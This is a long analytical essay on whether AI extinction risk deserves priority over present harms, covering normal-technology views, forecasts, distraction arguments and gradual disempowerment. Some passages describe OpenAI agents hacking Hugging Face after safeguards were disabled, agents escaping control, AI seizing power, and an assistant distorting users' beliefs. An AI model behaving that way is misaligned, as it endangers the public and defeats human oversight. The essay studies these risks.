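People's interests matter when the evidence is mainly what they say. An outsider can check a taxi company's crash rate without trusting the company, but she can't check an executive's private estimate of the risk of extinction. She should discount it and give more weight to people who lose money by speaking, such as Jacob Coxon, or who never had a stake. She should be as cautious about reassurance, since Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argued alongside Richards that extinction should not be a global priority, is a vice-president at Google. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor,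 Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) find it surprising that some of the industry's strongest critics share its executives' belief in an all-powerful superintelligence. Those critics want to slow the companies down, so the belief doesn't always serve the companies.

The argument from power is therefore stronger on who should decide than on which harm should come first. Even if extinction deserves priority, the companies that create the risk should not write the rules. Lazar and colleagues would go further and ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems built at all.

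### AI as a "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor develop several of these concerns into a general account of how AI will affect the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

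Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes four stages in the spread of AI. Researchers improve the models, companies build products on them, some people adopt the products early, and finally, and most slowly, whole organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric power until they had rearranged their factories around it, which took 40 years. Narayanan expects AI to follow a similar course over decades, and says the final stage has hardly begun even in software engineering.

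If AI does most of its good and harm through organisations that adopt it slowly, people will have time to notice problems and correct them. That is a reason to work on systems already in use. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not conclude that a catastrophe is impossible, and in 2026 they had to explain why slow adoption would prevent one.

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI really is a normal technology. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs, but thought the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons might justify stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They would rely mainly on resilience, making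 society better able to withstand an attack and recover from it, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. They think that restricting access to advanced models would gain only a few months, because freely available models are so close behind.

The essay from Imagining the Digital Future rejects this approach, arguing that all other resilience work is meaningless if humanity goes extinct. But that work could make extinction less likely, even if it would be meaningless afterwards. For example, screening DNA orders makes it harder to create a pathogen, whether a person or an AI system places the order.

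A more serious difficulty is that what Narayanan and Kapoor accept about attackers also applies to AI agents that act without instructions. The agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face did not wait for companies to reorganise. The history of electricity is good evidence that jobs will change slowly, but it is little evidence of how quickly an escaped agent could do damage. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the same defences work against attackers and such agents. That is true for known software flaws, but much less clear when a system finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

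Their position has also become more conditional. In July, Narayanan said the account holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves. In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, STABL, that will look for early signs of such a break. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it potentially transformative. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. But Narayanan accepts that self-improving systems might soon make large gains in the part of AI research where results are easy to measure, such as making a model run faster.

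Narayanan shares one fear with people who worry about losing control of AI. He thinks a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for dignity and democracy, even if the systems did what their makers intended. He would prevent it by refusing to hand over that power, and he criticises those who treat the handover as inevitable and only hope the systems will behave well.

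People on both sides dislike the label. Watters (2026), a critic of AI in education, objects to it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. *AI is not normal technology*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but people's motives for believing a claim are no better as evidence here than in the argument from power.

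### What short forecasts change

Much of the older debate set people alive today against people in the distant future. That framing makes less sense if the catastrophe could come within a decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other researcher Patel interviewed with Erdil, thinks it more likely than not that AI systems will speed up their own development and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20 per cent. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

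These figures are personal judgements and have the weaknesses critics describe. But if they are roughly right, most of the victims would be people alive now, since at current death rates more than nine in ten people alive today will still be alive in ten years. The objection that people who never exist can't be harmed would not apply to them. Discounting future losses would also make little difference. At 7 per cent a year, a loss five years away keeps 71 per cent of its weight, while a loss a century away keeps about a tenth of 1 per cent.

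Some arguments for putting present people first also support addressing existential risk if the danger is near. Jecker and colleagues draw on the African ethic of *ubuntu*, which stresses solidarity and may allow people to favour their own community over distant strangers. That ethic gives people a reason to protect their community if it could die within ten years. Loi and colleagues' point that focusing on existential risk costs companies nothing is also weaker if the danger lies in the models companies are training this year, because guarding against it means delaying their main product.

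The remaining disagreement is partly about probability. If AI systems that surpass every expert had an even chance of causing a catastrophe, Erdil's forecast would imply a 10 per cent risk and Kokotajlo's more than 25 per cent. Both think the difference between their forecasts is not huge and that the world needs a workable plan either way. They also disagree about how well such systems would treat people, so the gap between their risk estimates may be wider than these figures suggest. The gap between either of them and Richards and colleagues is wider still.

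The dispute is also about the kind of harm, so better forecasts alone won't settle it. Two people who agree on a 1 per cent existential risk can still disagree about whether a government should first repay claimants it has certainly wronged or reduce a danger to everyone, including those claimants.

Forecasts that superintelligence is only a few years away leave little time to learn from mistakes, but events will soon show whether they are right. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. If it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, that will be strong evidence against his forecast but much weaker evidence against Christiano's, which gives a two-in-three chance that nothing of the kind happens within a year.

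## Whether concern about extinction takes attention from present harms

A person can think present harms should come first without believing that worry about extinction makes those harms worse, though many critics do believe this. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru makes one form of the distraction claim, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She objects that AI executives market their products as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and that they lobby to police themselves to avoid liability under existing laws.

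The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is about cause and effect, so testing it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without that talk. Suppose charities spent $100 million on reducing present harms in 2022 and $150 million in 2026. If they would have spent $170 million in 2026 without the talk, it lowered that year's spending by $20 million, even though spending had risen since 2022. If they would have spent only $130 million, the talk raised spending by $20 million. Nobody can observe what charities would have spent without the talk, so all the evidence is indirect.

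### The steps of the argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles and interviews, roughly as follows:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates about AI policy, where they ask to regulate themselves.
3. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.
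5. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.
6. So talk of extinction distracts people from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt every premise of this argument. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the alarm about AI and the investment in generative AI, which grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives have a strong voice in AI policy, as they do in many industries, but tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play down dangers. Swoboda and colleagues also find little evidence that AI companies prefer to discuss distant risks. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators, which would be odd if it wanted people to talk about danger.

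On the fourth premise, they point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also cite evidence Grunewald collected in 2023 suggesting that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while alarm about extinction spread.

Under the fifth premise, attention is a fixed quantity. Swoboda and colleagues reject this as a general rule but accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer who worries about bias may put effort into cleaning the training data, while a developer who worries about loss of control may consider that work useless.

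These doubts are evidence against a large effect, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Most of the evidence shows that attention to present harms did not fall, but it might have grown more without talk of extinction. Such talk could also strengthen an existing pattern. For example, an executive who would have lobbied anyway may lobby more successfully if legislators think that only insiders understand the danger. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so readers may want evidence from people with less of a stake.

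### Experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim by studying public opinion. They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments in 2024, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few introductory lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject.

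In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
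|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Not asked | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level by luck alone, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 in the first experiment is significant, and it goes against the distraction claim.

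The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the only result that supports the claim. Before the adjustment, it looked very unlikely to be due to chance. Afterwards, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. People who had read about extinction seemed to think that immediate harms would matter slightly less if they happened. But they also rated those harms as more likely, though that result was weaker.

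In the third experiment, a larger group answered the same question, and the result was a small rise instead. The p-value that Hoes and Gilardi report implies that the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely, at least among Americans. The third experiment had no British participants, so British readers may have reacted differently.

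This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't quickly make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about distraction in politics and the press, because reading five headlines once is very different from months of news coverage. Participants can also rate both bias and extinction ten out of ten, but an editor with limited space who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about faulty benefits software. Comparing readers' ratings with those of people who read nothing can't measure that loss.

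In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made 1,063 Americans choose between messages in October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time from a set of 18 and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who were more receptive than most, existential risk came fourth out of six themes.

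This measures what persuades people, not what pushes other worries out of their minds. Still, extinction is unlikely to crowd out job losses if most people find it less compelling when they see the two together. Internet search data support the same conclusion. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the open letters and summits, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

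They want stronger policies to prevent extinction, and they conclude that campaigners should build demand for them by talking about jobs and children. A critic could reasonably call this another kind of distraction, because voters who fear for their jobs might get a law about pathogens instead of one about employment.

Both studies also predate the alarm of September 2026. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views, so an insider's warning can evidently reach people a campaign message does not.

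### Separate research fields

Counts by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh and by Roytburg and Miller show that AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly work apart. This separation doesn't establish that concern about extinction takes attention from present harms. Dentists and heart surgeons also rarely write papers together, but that isn't evidence that heart surgery takes money from dentistry.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that 95.4 per cent of papers ignore the other field also depends on a demanding definition of engagement. Their language model gave each paper two separate scores from one to four, for how far it discussed the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. A paper that scored below three on both counted as disengaged. That includes about a fifth of all the ethics papers and a third of the safety papers, which mentioned the other field only in passing.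 When the researchers scored a sample themselves, they agreed with the model only moderately at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, but the improved agreement is a less independent check.

Only 1.5 per cent of ethics papers rejected the safety field's outlook altogether, but that was more than four times the share of safety papers that rejected the ethics field's. One of the ethics papers' objections was that focusing on future threats hides present harms. This claim is therefore one of the few subjects on which the two fields engage with each other.

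Roytburg and Miller stress how few people connect the safety and ethics communities. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two communities. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration would appear however they divided the authors. Their better evidence of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each field are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random, a real but not enormous gap.

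To show that safety research draws people away from ethics, someone would have to follow careers and grants and ask what new safety researchers would have done otherwise. In Roytburg and Miller's data, the twelve conferences published 102,329 papers, of which 6,442, or about 6 per cent, dealt with safety or ethics. If safety researchers had instead been distributed among the other subjects in proportion to each subject's size, about three in every hundred would have worked on ethics. The true share is probably higher, because a student who cares about AI's effects on society might consider both fields. But most of the competition for researchers' time comes from other areas of AI.

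### Who pays for each kind of work

Displacement should be easier to find in funding, because a dollar given to one cause can't go to the other. Nobody keeps a complete account of spending on either kind of work. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, guesses that the people he calls "Doomers" have raised close to a billion dollars, possibly more. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, accounts for at least $336 million.

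The largest recent pledge for work on present harms is Humanity AI. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur, Omidyar and Ford, committed $500 million over five years to work on AI's effects on areas such as jobs, education, democracy and culture. This amount is only loosely comparable with Marcus's figure, because his is a guess about past fundraising, while Humanity AI's is a pledge that covers much more than faulty decisions.

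Even exact totals would not show whether one cause took money from the other. That depends on what the donors would have done instead:

loss to present harms = money given for existential risk × share that donors would otherwise have given to present harms

If donors have given $1 billion to reduce extinction risk, and 2 per cent of it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, that work has lost $20 million. If the share is 50 per cent, it has lost $500 million.

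The low figure is probably closer to the truth for the largest donors. Coefficient Giving's other main causes include malaria, pandemics and the treatment of farm animals. If it lost interest in extinction, it would be more likely to buy mosquito nets than to pay for audits of hiring software. Most of the foundations that fund work on present harms come from a separate tradition of civil rights and social justice, and they did not withdraw when talk of extinction spread. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the open letters, it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The letters evidently didn't prevent this increase, though they may have had nothing to do with it.

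Concern about extinction is more likely to displace work on present harms in governments, where one budget often has to cover both. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. This is the clearest case of a public body setting aside a present harm to work on more severe risks, but ministers cited national security and crime as their reasons, not extinction. Some people who worry about extinction complain of the opposite effect. They think politicians who dislike rules about bias have come to distrust anything called "safety".

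Technology companies have cut work on both present harms and extinction risk. Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in early 2023, shortly before the letter calling for a pause. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team it had created a year earlier to study how to control superintelligence. Both kinds of work were more obviously competing for money with new products than with each other. If they had been competing with each other, one of them should have gained.

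### Laws on advanced models and on automated decisions

Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on legislation ends in 2024. Since then, rules aimed at catastrophes have made more progress, while rules on automated decisions have had mixed results.

| Measure | What it covers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, 2023 | Both severe risks and harms such as bias and fraud | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
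| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Catastrophes involving the largest models | Newsom vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophes involving the largest models | Newsom signed it |
| California's SB 7, 2025 | Automated decisions about workers | Newsom vetoed it |
| California's privacy rules, 2025 | Automated decisions by businesses about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters | Regulators approved them, and businesses must comply from January 2027 |
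| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments by companies at the forefront of AI | Six companies agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors |

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who give warnings. The law covers catastrophes involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. Robodebt would not have counted, however many people it harmed, because it ran on a simple formula.

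Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed SB 7. It would have made employers tell workers when software helped to decide about their jobs, and would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. Taken by themselves, these two decisions look as if concern about catastrophes displaced action on present harms, because Newsom took credit for acting on AI by signing the bill about catastrophes while workers got none of the protections in SB 7.

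Newsom said he vetoed SB 7 because it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools, and because he wanted to see how the new privacy rules worked before adding to them. He had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier partly because it might burden AI companies. He dealt with about 900 bills the year he vetoed SB 7, so SB 53 did not keep him from considering it. The burden on business therefore explains the vetoes better than distraction does, although signing SB 53 may have made it easier for him to reject SB 7.

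The White House accord fits Gebru's complaint better. Companies signed it with President Trump three weeks after Coxon resigned. It is voluntary, and its safety teams and auditors are for companies that build AI, not for a housing agency that uses it. It gives a claimant whose payments stop no right to an explanation. But to show that concern about extinction took attention from her, a critic would need some evidence that the administration would otherwise have protected her, and there is evidence that it would not have. In December 2025, nine months before the alarm, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that the ban might force AI models to give false answers.

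Europe also offers some support for the distraction claim. The EU began applying its duties for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models on schedule in August 2025, but it postponed the AI Act's duties for systems used to assess people for jobs or benefits. Its reasons were unfinished technical standards and the cost to industry, which have little to do with extinction. Still, the delay shows that a government choosing which rules to enforce first can leave those that protect benefit claimants until last.

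Biden's order suggests that the two causes can also advance or suffer together. It included both rules on bias and fraud and tests of the most powerful models, and Trump set back both causes when he revoked it. Arvind Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the ethics and safety camps had often benefited from each other's influence on policy, even though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

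Concern about extinction may not reduce concern about present harms, because learning about one danger can make people more wary of related ones. Someone who learns that her car's brakes are faulty doesn't become calmer about the airbags, and someone who hears that AI agents have escaped from a laboratory may become more suspicious of the program that scores her benefit claim. This only holds while people have enough attention for both worries. A regulator with ten inspectors still has to decide whether to send them to OpenAI or to the welfare agency.

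### Whether fear of AI makes its makers richer

The critics of September 2026 also linked talk of extinction to the AI industry's wealth. Lennard complained that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow very rich. Marcus thinks a decade of warnings has made the leading companies "wealthier and more powerful", because investors put in billions more each time someone says that AI will kill everyone. Ball, a science writer, suggests that alarm can help sell AI, since a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. He doesn't think the alarm is simply a cynical trick, and believes that Coxon was sincere.

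This is a weak explanation of why investors buy. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the letter calling for a pause. ChatGPT's success had already given investors an obvious reason to expect profits, without any talk of extinction. Marcus offers no comparison that would separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products.

His charge is much stronger as an account of how the companies began. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to make advanced AI safe, and Open Philanthropy gave the company $30 million in 2017. Anthropic also grew out of worries about safety, and Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to research on existential risk, led its first large funding round in 2021. Fear of AI therefore helped to create two of the leading AI companies. People who share that fear have good reason to regret this, but it is a separate matter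 from whether the fear takes attention from present harms, because the companies would be just as rich if newspapers wrote about wrongly stopped benefits every day.

In his October essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, so that journalists ask how likely extinction is and seldom ask why people in the industry count as the experts. His best example, from the earlier article, is the coverage of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Many reports said that the AI had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

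This kind of distraction would not appear in a count of articles or grants, because the incident received plenty of attention. It shifts blame from a company to its product, much as a welfare director might blame the program she chose for a wrongful suspension. People who fear losing control of AI can believe that the agents' behaviour was a warning and still hold OpenAI responsible for leaving the route open.

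## Whether today's delegation could lead to existential catastrophe

People who worry about wrongly stopped benefits and people who worry about extinction would have less to argue about if one problem could grow into the other. Researchers have described two ways this could happen without a sudden loss of control to a superintelligent machine. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks that many small harms from AI could weaken society until a shock destroys it. Another group of researchers thinks that society could keep running smoothly while people lost the power to change it.

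### How small harms could end in collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture decisive risk. In it, one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which wear down society's ability to recover until something triggers a collapse that it can't reverse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. The process has four stages:

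1. An AI system causes a local disturbance, such as a trading error.
2. The disturbance spreads to whatever depends on that system.
3. Several disturbances make one another worse.
4. Past some threshold, a modest shock brings down the whole system.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible to agree on facts. Criminals break into networks through household devices, and people censor themselves because they assume the state is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust the authorities. Errors in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications get worse under the strain.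 Governments are too busy with domestic problems to act together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

A housing agency's mistakes would play a small part in this scenario, by adding to the distrust and to the number of people with nothing to fall back on. The blackout would be a disaster even without the earlier harms, so their contribution to existential risk depends on how much they reduce the chance of recovery. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such an attack, and a healthy society would fail to recover from it one time in 1,000. The existential risk is then 0.01 per cent. If years of smaller harms raise the chance of failure to one in 50, the risk becomes 0.2 per cent, and those harms account for 95 per cent of it.

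These figures are invented, and Kasirzadeh offers no real ones. She says researchers still need methods for calculating how small risks combine. She also accepts that some social harms have no existential implications, so her argument doesn't imply that every present harm matters as a possible contributor to extinction.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon became global. The pandemic is stronger evidence that crises spread than that they last, since the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019.

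### How people could lose influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a quieter route, which they call gradual disempowerment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and cooperation.
2. As AI systems replace human labour and thought, these systems will need people less.
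3. They will then have less reason to serve people, and voting and buying will also lose much of their force.
4. Lost influence in one area will weaken people in the others, because wealth affects politics and both affect culture.
5. The loss could become irreversible, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

In the economy, a firm without employees doesn't have to worry about strikes, and people without wages matter less as customers. In culture, AI systems could produce most of the news, stories and arguments, and the ones that spread fastest might not be good for people. A state that taxed AI companies instead of wages, and used machines as police, would depend less on healthy, educated or willing citizens.

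All of this could happen at the housing agency without anyone deciding to exclude people. At first, software scores claims and caseworkers decide them. Because the software makes fewer mistakes than they do, the agency lets it decide and cuts its caseworkers from 500 to 20, so hardly anyone is left who could refuse to carry out a cruel rule. Claimants have AI assistants write their appeals, another AI system answers them, and few people on either side still know the rules. Meanwhile, most government revenue comes to depend on a few AI companies, so it no longer hurts the budget when people lose their homes and can't work.

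Voters can still elect a minister who promises to change the rules. But she relies on AI systems to predict what a change would do, and she has no staff who could run the agency differently. Claimants may be comfortably housed throughout, but they have lost the ability to do anything about it if they lose that housing.

The third premise is open to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people. A government that ignored an election today would need officials and soldiers to obey it, and some would refuse. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Many of their governments pay little attention to citizens whose taxes they don't need, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. That suggests strong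 institutions can survive the change if people build them beforehand.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum reply, includes a guess that catastrophes of this kind are about a tenth as likely as those caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It also raises the question of why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged.

### Why people might not correct the harms

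Institutions make mistakes all the time without collapsing, because people correct them. If an agency makes the same number of new errors each year and corrects a fixed share of those outstanding, the backlog eventually settles at:

outstanding errors = new errors per year ÷ share corrected per year

If there are 1,000 new errors a year and the agency corrects half the backlog each year, the backlog settles at 2,000. If the agency corrects only a tenth, it settles at 10,000, which is much worse but still stable. The harm keeps growing only if the share corrected keeps falling. This would happen if the staff could handle no more than 500 cases a year, since the backlog would then grow by 500 every year.

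*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a way that people's ability to correct errors could decline. Selective public outrage makes human deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more. People then get out of practice and eventually can't challenge the system's decisions at all. The early steps are believable because people in the experiments on human oversight already struggle to notice an algorithm's mistakes. The last step is a much larger claim and so far rests on theory.

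Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they treat people as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. The workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so he thinks a single worldwide slide is unlikely.

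This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the default outcome. It is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram allows for partial recoveries and who describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more surveillance. Resistance also doesn't guarantee a good result. The machine-breakers lost, and Kulveit's group expects AI to strengthen the security forces that would face a revolt. Jedlička also thinks that the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause serious social conflict, which might be the shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

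Precautionary rules can also fail to prevent gradual harm. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that accumulative risks are especially hard to address. Suppose a regulator blocks any development that adds more than one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. A hundred developments that each add a tenth of a point would all pass, and together they would add ten points.

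### Whether the loss would be permanent, and whether "existential" is the right word

Delegation by itself is not a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment, which are that people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. The housing agency's delegation meets neither condition as long as a new government could hire caseworkers and switch the program off. It would come closer if nobody knew how to decide a claim and the payment system couldn't run without the software.

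No government or ruling class has held power permanently, which is a reason to doubt that AI would make any arrangement last forever. But rulers have usually fallen because they died, ran out of money or lost the loyalty of their soldiers. AI systems that could be copied and didn't depend on human soldiers would remove some of those causes. This makes the history less reassuring, though it doesn't justify assuming that AI would make an arrangement permanent.

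Some people think the word "existential" should be kept for extinction. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who study how humanity might survive advanced AI, acknowledge that their definition left out a future in which people survive with very poor lives. They think the choice of definition depends on what is useful. They also think such a future is unlikely, because AI systems that competed with people for resources would have little reason to stop at leaving them poor.

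That reply addresses misery but not comfortable powerlessness, the outcome Kulveit's group fears. Calling such powerlessness existential is reasonable in the broad sense of the term, provided it is permanent. It would be misleading to add its probability to the probability of extinction and present the total as the chance that everyone dies. Someone who cares mainly about deaths should give it much less weight than extinction.

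How quickly a catastrophe develops does not determine how it ends. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI systems might gather power slowly and then kill everyone at once, while a sudden nuclear war might leave survivors living at bare subsistence.

### Attempts to measure disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) was the first large study of whether AI assistants disempower their users. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Most of the data came from Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. Two of their co-authors had helped write the gradual disempowerment paper.

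Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages dozens of times and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks higher than average, and companies use such ratings in training.

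Moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the data came only from users who chose to give feedback, so the mix of users may have changed. They mostly measured the potential for harm, not harm itself. They studied individuals, whereas the argument about gradual disempowerment mainly concerns institutions.

The study usefully distinguishes losing a skill from losing power. A driver who relies on satellite navigation loses little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. Similarly, a caseworker can safely forget how to do long division but still needs to know how to tell whether a claim is valid.

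*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula instead of data:

disempowerment = what a person could have achieved without the adviser − what she can now expect to achieve

Both amounts are judged by the goals she had at the start. If she could have secured 70 units of what she wanted without the adviser and can now expect 80, the adviser has helped her. If she can expect only 60, she has lost 10. The formula makes the idea precise, but what she would have achieved alone is hard to observe.

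An auditor testing institutions would need different measures, which could include how many claims staff can still decide without the software, how long it would take to replace, and how often elected officials succeed in changing its rules. If all three got worse across many agencies for years, the argument would have much better support than it does now.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing power to AI

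In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November 2026, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will eventually give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions.

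Two of Amodei's rivals disagreed with him. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, 2026). Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He also accused rival executives of relying on slogans, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, 2026).

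In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei opposes letting AI govern but says it is often desirable to let it carry out tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He also says it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to build more powerful AI by itself.

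The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't answer the argument about gradual disempowerment. The housing agency can hand over one task after another, each step looking like letting software drive a car, without anyone ever voting to let software govern housing. Anthropic said that Claude was already writing over 90 per cent of its code in September, which shows how far this can go. Altman and Wang face the same difficulty, because their companies also make AI systems that take over people's tasks.

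The case for handing control to AI is more serious than the word "surrender" suggests. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI system with the right values might govern better. It could also give people more effective control over their circumstances, so refusing its help could be a grave mistake.

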